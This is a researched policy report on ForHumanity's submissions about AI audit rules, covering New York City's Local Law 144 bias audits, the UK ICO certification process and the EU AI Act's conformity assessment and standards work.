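ADP, a payroll company that also sells hiring tools, spoke just before Carrier and asked the city to go back to the September definition. Its chief privacy officer, Jason Albert, said that people inside a company often know its systems best. He called the market for outside AI audits "nascent".

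The US Chamber of Commerce made the same request in its written comments to DCWP. It said the new definition would raise costs and might hinder hiring. It also pointed out that there were no universal standards or certifications for outside audits, so nobody could guarantee that an auditor's methods were valid.

Albert's argument would be stronger if the audit had to explain why a tool treats two groups differently, because inside knowledge helps with that. The city only asks for the rates and ratios. A company's experts can also explain the system to an outside auditor without doing the audit themselves.

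The Chamber was right about the lack of standards, but in-house auditors had none either, so this was hardly a reason to prefer them. It was a better argument for certifying auditors, which ForHumanity was offering to do. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asked the city to set professional standards for auditors but didn't mention ForHumanity's.

Several others defended the revision. Merve Hickok, the founder of AIethicist.org, congratulated the department on clarifying independence, and BABL AI welcomed the tighter requirements. Both have some connection to ForHumanity, because Hickok and Brown had co-written a 2021 paper on bias in datasets with Carrier. CDT wanted the definition to go further and require an auditor to exercise impartial judgement, not just be capable of it.

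### Which tools count

Carrier spent more of his testimony on scope than on independence. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's drafts narrowed this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The September draft had said "overrule or modify", but the department cut "or modify" in December.

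This made the audit easy for employers to avoid. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had pointed out in October that an employer could give two tools equal weight and have neither audited. Brown told the January hearing that most tools are meant to assist recruiters, so an employer could say that the score was one factor among many. Selvena Brooks-Powers, a council member who had voted for the law, similarly said that people always play some part in hiring, so a strict reading would let employers evade the law.

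The department had also defined machine learning and related techniques by three conditions, all of which a tool had to meet. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, gave the example of a program that scores résumés by counting words that match the job description. Such a program isn't trained on data, so it would fall outside the definition even though it can reproduce old biases. ForHumanity warned that vendors would make their tools cruder to escape the law. It said some were already exploiting the wording but didn't name any.

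ForHumanity's proposed remedy was much too broad for the department to adopt. Carrier wanted DCWP to use the definition of "automated system" in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers almost any software that helps people make decisions. He called any deviation from it "a reckless challenge to Federal level experts". But the Blueprint was not binding, and the Council had already defined AEDTs in the law.

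He also asked DCWP to adopt a list of 13 categories of tools with 58 uses, although the attached table has about 80 entries. The entries include chair sensors that time workers' breaks, software that docks pay, and writing assistants such as Grammarly. Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion, so DCWP had no power to regulate most of them.

Other critics proposed simple edits. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, suggested deleting the words about weight and restoring "or modify". The Chamber wanted a narrower rule that would count only tools employers rely on exclusively. DCWP kept its three situations in the final rule.

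The department loosened the definition of machine learning by removing the third condition, on cross-validation and the use of training and testing data. HireVue had said at the hearing that cross-validation is optional, so a vendor could avoid the law by skipping it. The edit is closer to HireVue's complaint than to ForHumanity's request to drop the whole definition.

ForHumanity's remaining complaint was that the audit looked only at outcomes. It wanted auditors to examine a tool's data and design too, and its 2022 letter asked for more attention to disabled applicants. The law allowed this, because under it a bias audit is "not limited to" testing for unequal outcomes by race and sex. But DCWP required only those tests.

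| ForHumanity's request | What the city did | Others who raised it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use auditors from outside the employer and vendor | Required them from December 2022 | CDT; Fetzer and BABL AI asked for clarity | Won, with others |
| Adopt the full Sarbanes-Oxley, PCAOB and SEC standard | Used parts of the SEC's rule, without its limits on other services | BABL AI | Partly won |
| Widen the definition of an AEDT | Kept the three situations | BABL AI, Hickok, CDT, Brooks-Powers and many more | Lost |
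| Drop the definition of machine learning | Removed one of three conditions | BABL AI and Hickok; HireVue on that condition | Partly won |
| Audit data and design as well as outcomes | Required outcome tests only | NYCLU | Lost |
| Adopt the list of 13 categories | Adopted no list | Credo AI wanted examples of covered tools | Lost |
| Approve ForHumanity's audit scheme | Approved no scheme | The Future of Privacy Forum wanted standards for auditors | Lost |

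### What employers did

Few employers published audits. Student investigators for Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs didn't meet the definition. Outsiders can't tell these cases from violations, because employers don't have to publish why they think they are exempt. Jacob Metcalf, a co-author of the study, had warned the city about this in January 2023. Writing on behalf of the research institute Data & Society, he said that nearly every employer could find a reading of the rule that exempted it from an audit.

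The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. DCWP relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, three-quarters never reached the right department. Even if the helpline had worked, complaints would have revealed only some violations, because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them.

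A stricter independence rule could have made those 18 reports more trustworthy, but it could not have added to their number, because an employer only needs an auditor once it accepts that the law applies to its tool. It might even have discouraged a few employers by making auditors harder to find. ForHumanity's request on scope addressed the larger problem, and Carrier's warning that narrow definitions would let companies avoid the law has proved largely right. A modest edit like Sanford Heisler Sharp's would have fixed some of this, but employers would still have decided for themselves whether they were covered, with almost nobody checking.

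## What has come of its submissions in the UK and the European Union?

ForHumanity says it is still waiting for a regulator in the UK or the EU to approve one of its certification schemes. It also advises the committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act, but the committee drafts in confidence, so outsiders can't tell what ForHumanity has contributed. The Act lets most providers of high-risk AI check their own systems, an arrangement ForHumanity argues against.

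### How the UK approves a certification scheme

Under the UK GDPR, a company can ask an accredited body to certify how it handles personal data in a particular product or service, such as a bank's online banking. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) approves the criteria, and UKAS, the national accreditation body, accredits the certifiers.

The ICO's *How do we develop a certification scheme?* sets out the steps. The scheme's owner first sends a proposal that explains what the scheme covers and gives evidence of demand for it. If the ICO accepts the proposal, the owner drafts the criteria, and the ICO checks them against UK data-protection law. The criteria must do more than restate the law, and an auditor must be able to measure whether a company meets them. ForHumanity's yes-or-no drafting suits the second requirement. UKAS then makes its own assessment, at the owner's expense. It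 also requires the owner to show that the scheme works by trying it out on several volunteer organisations.

### ForHumanity's two UK schemes

ForHumanity's *UK GDPR* describes version 2.6 of its main scheme, which can cover any system that processes personal data, with or without AI. A company seeking certification chooses which systems to submit and sets their boundaries in its contract with the auditor. ForHumanity leaves the company responsible for submitting every system that needs an audit, so a company could get only its most compliant system certified.

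Many of the requirements concern responsibility inside the company. ForHumanity asks for the same three committees it described to NIST, which cover algorithmic risk, ethics and children's data. It also suggests a fourth, led by the company's data protection officer, to oversee personal data.

An operator must also be able to stop a system from processing personal data and make it delete data on request. ForHumanity won't certify a system whose autonomy prevents this. An AI agent that copied customer records to places where its operator couldn't erase them would presumably fail.

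The second scheme covers online services that children are likely to use, even if they aren't aimed at children, including social media, games and connected toys. It follows the Children's Code, the ICO's rules on designing such services. ForHumanity's *Children's Code* dates the start of this work to March 2021 and gives the current version as 1.6. A company must also hold a UK GDPR certificate, because the children's scheme leaves out basics such as collecting no more data than necessary.

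ForHumanity lists the children's scheme as "waiting for approval by ICO" and the main one as "in progress". It doesn't give a submission date for either, but it had sent the ICO a UK GDPR scheme by September 2021, so that scheme had been pending for about five years by 2026.

### The schemes the ICO did approve

The ICO approved its first three sets of certification criteria on 19 August 2021, according to WiredGov's *New certification schemes will “raise the bar” of data protection* (2021). It had approved two more by February 2024.

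| Scheme | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Age Check Certification Scheme | Approved August 2021 |
| Children's online privacy | Age Check Certification Scheme | Approved August 2021 |
| Disposal of IT equipment | ADISA | Approved August 2021 |
| Training and qualification services | APM Group and The Trust Bridge | Approved March 2023 |
| Legal services | 2twenty4 Consulting | Approved February 2024 |
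| Any processing of personal data | ForHumanity | "In progress" |
| Online services children are likely to use | ForHumanity | "Waiting for approval by ICO" |

The ICO's *Certification FAQs*, updated in February 2026, gives examples of approved schemes in the same five fields. The ICO doesn't present the list as complete, but ForHumanity would be unlikely to describe a scheme as pending if the ICO had approved it.

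The legal services scheme is the best comparison. Its owner, a consultancy in Hastings, applied on 24 August 2021, according to the application form released by the ICO. That was three weeks before ForHumanity's letter to NIST. The ICO (2024) announced that it had approved the scheme about two and a half years after the application. The consultancy had applied with version 1, and the approved version was 12.3, according to the ICO's register entry, *Legal Services Operational Privacy Certification Scheme (LOCS)*.

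The training scheme also needed many drafts. APMG's *UK GDPR Compliance Certification Scheme* (2022) lists versions from 1.0 in June 2021 to 6.2 in May 2022, and approval took almost another year. Slow progress and repeated drafting are therefore normal, but ForHumanity has waited about twice as long as the consultancy did.

In their 2021 letter, Carrier and colleagues used the phrase "government approved audit criteria", which fairly describes what ForHumanity wants. The UK had such criteria by then, but ForHumanity hadn't written them.

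### Why the approval may be taking so long

ForHumanity gives no reason for the delay, but it may be that its main scheme is too broad. Each of the five approved schemes deals with a particular kind of service, whereas ForHumanity's covers almost any use of personal data. The ICO allows general schemes, but they must be specific enough to make a certificate meaningful. Yes-or-no rules that work for a hospital, a payroll firm and a chatbot are harder to write than rules for wiping old computers.

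The committees may be another obstacle. The ICO wants criteria to address data processing itself, and accepts rules on management only as part of a scheme. It also wants any criteria that apply to very small firms to scale down to their size. ForHumanity says its scheme suits organisations of any size, but a company with five employees could hardly staff three committees meant to prevent conflicts of interest.

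The children's scheme has a competitor. The ICO approved the Age Check Certification Scheme's criteria on children's privacy five months after ForHumanity began drafting its own. When a new scheme resembles an approved one, the ICO looks for evidence of "added value". ForHumanity could cite its rules on AI and ethics, but it would need to show that companies, the public or regulators want them.

Cost could also matter, since UKAS charges for its assessment and ForHumanity described itself as unfunded in 2021. These explanations are guesses, and ForHumanity may also have stopped pursuing approval without updating its website.

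In January 2022, without waiting for approval of the schemes, ForHumanity launched a set of courses that included both. The courses were free at first, but people had to pay for the certification exams. Those who pass may be well prepared to advise companies, but they can't issue an official certificate under criteria the ICO hasn't approved. The ICO says in its FAQs that unapproved certificates don't give the same assurance that a company is complying with the law.

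It is unclear whether ForHumanity has also answered UK government consultations on AI or given evidence to Parliament.

### The EU GDPR scheme

ForHumanity has made little visible progress with its European version either. It says it submitted a scheme for data controllers (the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data) to "European Data Authorities". It doesn't name an authority, and still writes about what the scheme could do "if approved".

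Knowing the name of the authority would help outsiders check ForHumanity's application. The European Data Protection Board's register, *Certification mechanisms, seals and marks*, lists one responsible authority for each scheme. For example, Luxembourg's authority handled Europrivacy, which has an EU-wide seal, and the Dutch authority handled Brand Compliance's scheme, which has only national approval. ForHumanity doesn't say which kind of approval it applied for.

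### Who checks high-risk AI under the AI Act?

According to its *EU AI Act*, ForHumanity has two sets of criteria for the AI Act, one for companies that provide AI systems and one for companies that use them. It is unclear whether ForHumanity also sent the European Commission comments on the proposed Act or responded to later consultations.

Carrier wants independent outsiders to audit every high-risk system, but the Act requires an outside check for only some of them. A provider must complete this check, called a conformity assessment, before selling the system or putting it into use. "Notified bodies" carry out the checks. These are testing and certification organisations that a national authority has assessed and designated (WilmerHale, *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union's AI Act*, 2024).

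The table combines the division of work in the Act as lawmakers adopted it in 2024 with the dates that apply since the 2026 amendments:

| High-risk system | Who checks it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification | Outside body, unless the provider has applied the official standards and chooses to check itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
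| AI in products that already need an outside check, such as some medical devices | Outside body, under existing product law | 2 August 2028 |

The original dates were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. EU lawmakers postponed both in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026.

The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment on the grounds that professional certifiers know product safety, but AI poses different risks in fields such as hiring and lending. Lawmakers therefore limited outside checks "at least in an initial phase". ADP similarly argued in New York that the market for AI audits was too young.

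In June 2021 the EU's own data-protection authorities asked lawmakers to make outside checks the general rule for high-risk AI. *Draft AI Act*, by the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, asked for more transparency and stronger enforcement, which would at least help regulators catch careless self-assessments.

The argument that certifiers lack experience should weaken with time, and the 2024 text lets the Commission extend outside checks to more of the listed uses. But certifiers will gain experience slowly if the law rarely requires anyone to hire them. Because of the postponement, there will also be little evidence before December 2027 of how well providers assess themselves.

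Self-assessment under the Act is stricter than the self-regulation that Carrier and colleagues criticised in 2021, because providers must check themselves against legal requirements and national authorities can investigate and fine them. How much this helps depends on how actively the authorities investigate, and New York's regulator did little investigating.

The EU and New York regulate hiring software differently. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. Its provider will have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight, which is close to the wider examination of data and design that ForHumanity wanted from New York. But the provider can check its own compliance, whereas New York requires an outside auditor, who checks much less. ForHumanity wanted the EU's requirements and New York's outside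 auditor, but neither place has adopted both.

### The standards committee

The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from the European standards bodies. Regulators presume that a system that conforms to such a standard meets the matching requirements. Conforming to ForHumanity's own criteria for the Act creates no such presumption, so a company can use them to prepare but would still have to show that it had met the law.

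JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, has been writing most of these standards since June 2021. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that lawmakers gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had been published, on quality management for AI providers.

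Most experts join the committee through their national standards body, but some organisations attend in their own right as liaisons. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists ForHumanity among the nonprofits at a committee meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, for which about 200 people had registered. The others included Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. Liaisons can follow the drafting and comment on it, but only the national bodies vote, so ForHumanity has to persuade national delegations to support its proposals.

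It may have done so, but the public record can't show it. According to ETUC, confidentiality rules cover all ongoing projects, so outsiders can't see who suggested a clause or whether the committee accepted it. The European Ombudsman has questioned the European Commission about how transparent this process is and who gets to take part.

Two of the committee's projects are close to ForHumanity's interests. The first is a framework for conformity assessment. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the committee had relaunched the editorial team and hoped to release a draft for public comment by February 2026. The framework was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists conformity assessment among the ten areas in which the Commission had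 asked for standards, so ForHumanity can't take credit for the project's existence, though it may have influenced the contents.

The second is a standard on the skills that professional AI ethicists need, which the committee had published by July 2026. ForHumanity has long wanted trained people to make ethical decisions about AI, and its *Projects* describes an ethics committee of trained "Ethics Officers". The shared subject is weak evidence of influence, since other members of the standards committee care about ethics too. A better test would be to compare the standard's wording with ForHumanity's earlier texts, as with the passages on residual risk in NIST's framework.

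Completing the standards could also work against ForHumanity, even though it is advising a committee working on them, because it will make one of the Act's few compulsory outside checks optional. A provider of a biometric system must have an outside body check it until the relevant standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, exist. After that, a provider that has fully applied them can check the system itself.

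ForHumanity's view of other organizations' standards seems to have changed. In 2021 it considered none of the available AI standards relevant to its certification schemes. It now promotes CORE, a general governance scheme, as meeting "current international standards" as well as regional AI laws. There are many more standards to meet than there were in 2021. By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 standards and related documents, and its international counterpart had published 44, including one on the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

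The earlier complaint had some merit, though. ETUC notes that ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard on managing AI, doesn't cover everything the Act requires of a provider's quality management, so JTC 21 had to write a separate European standard.
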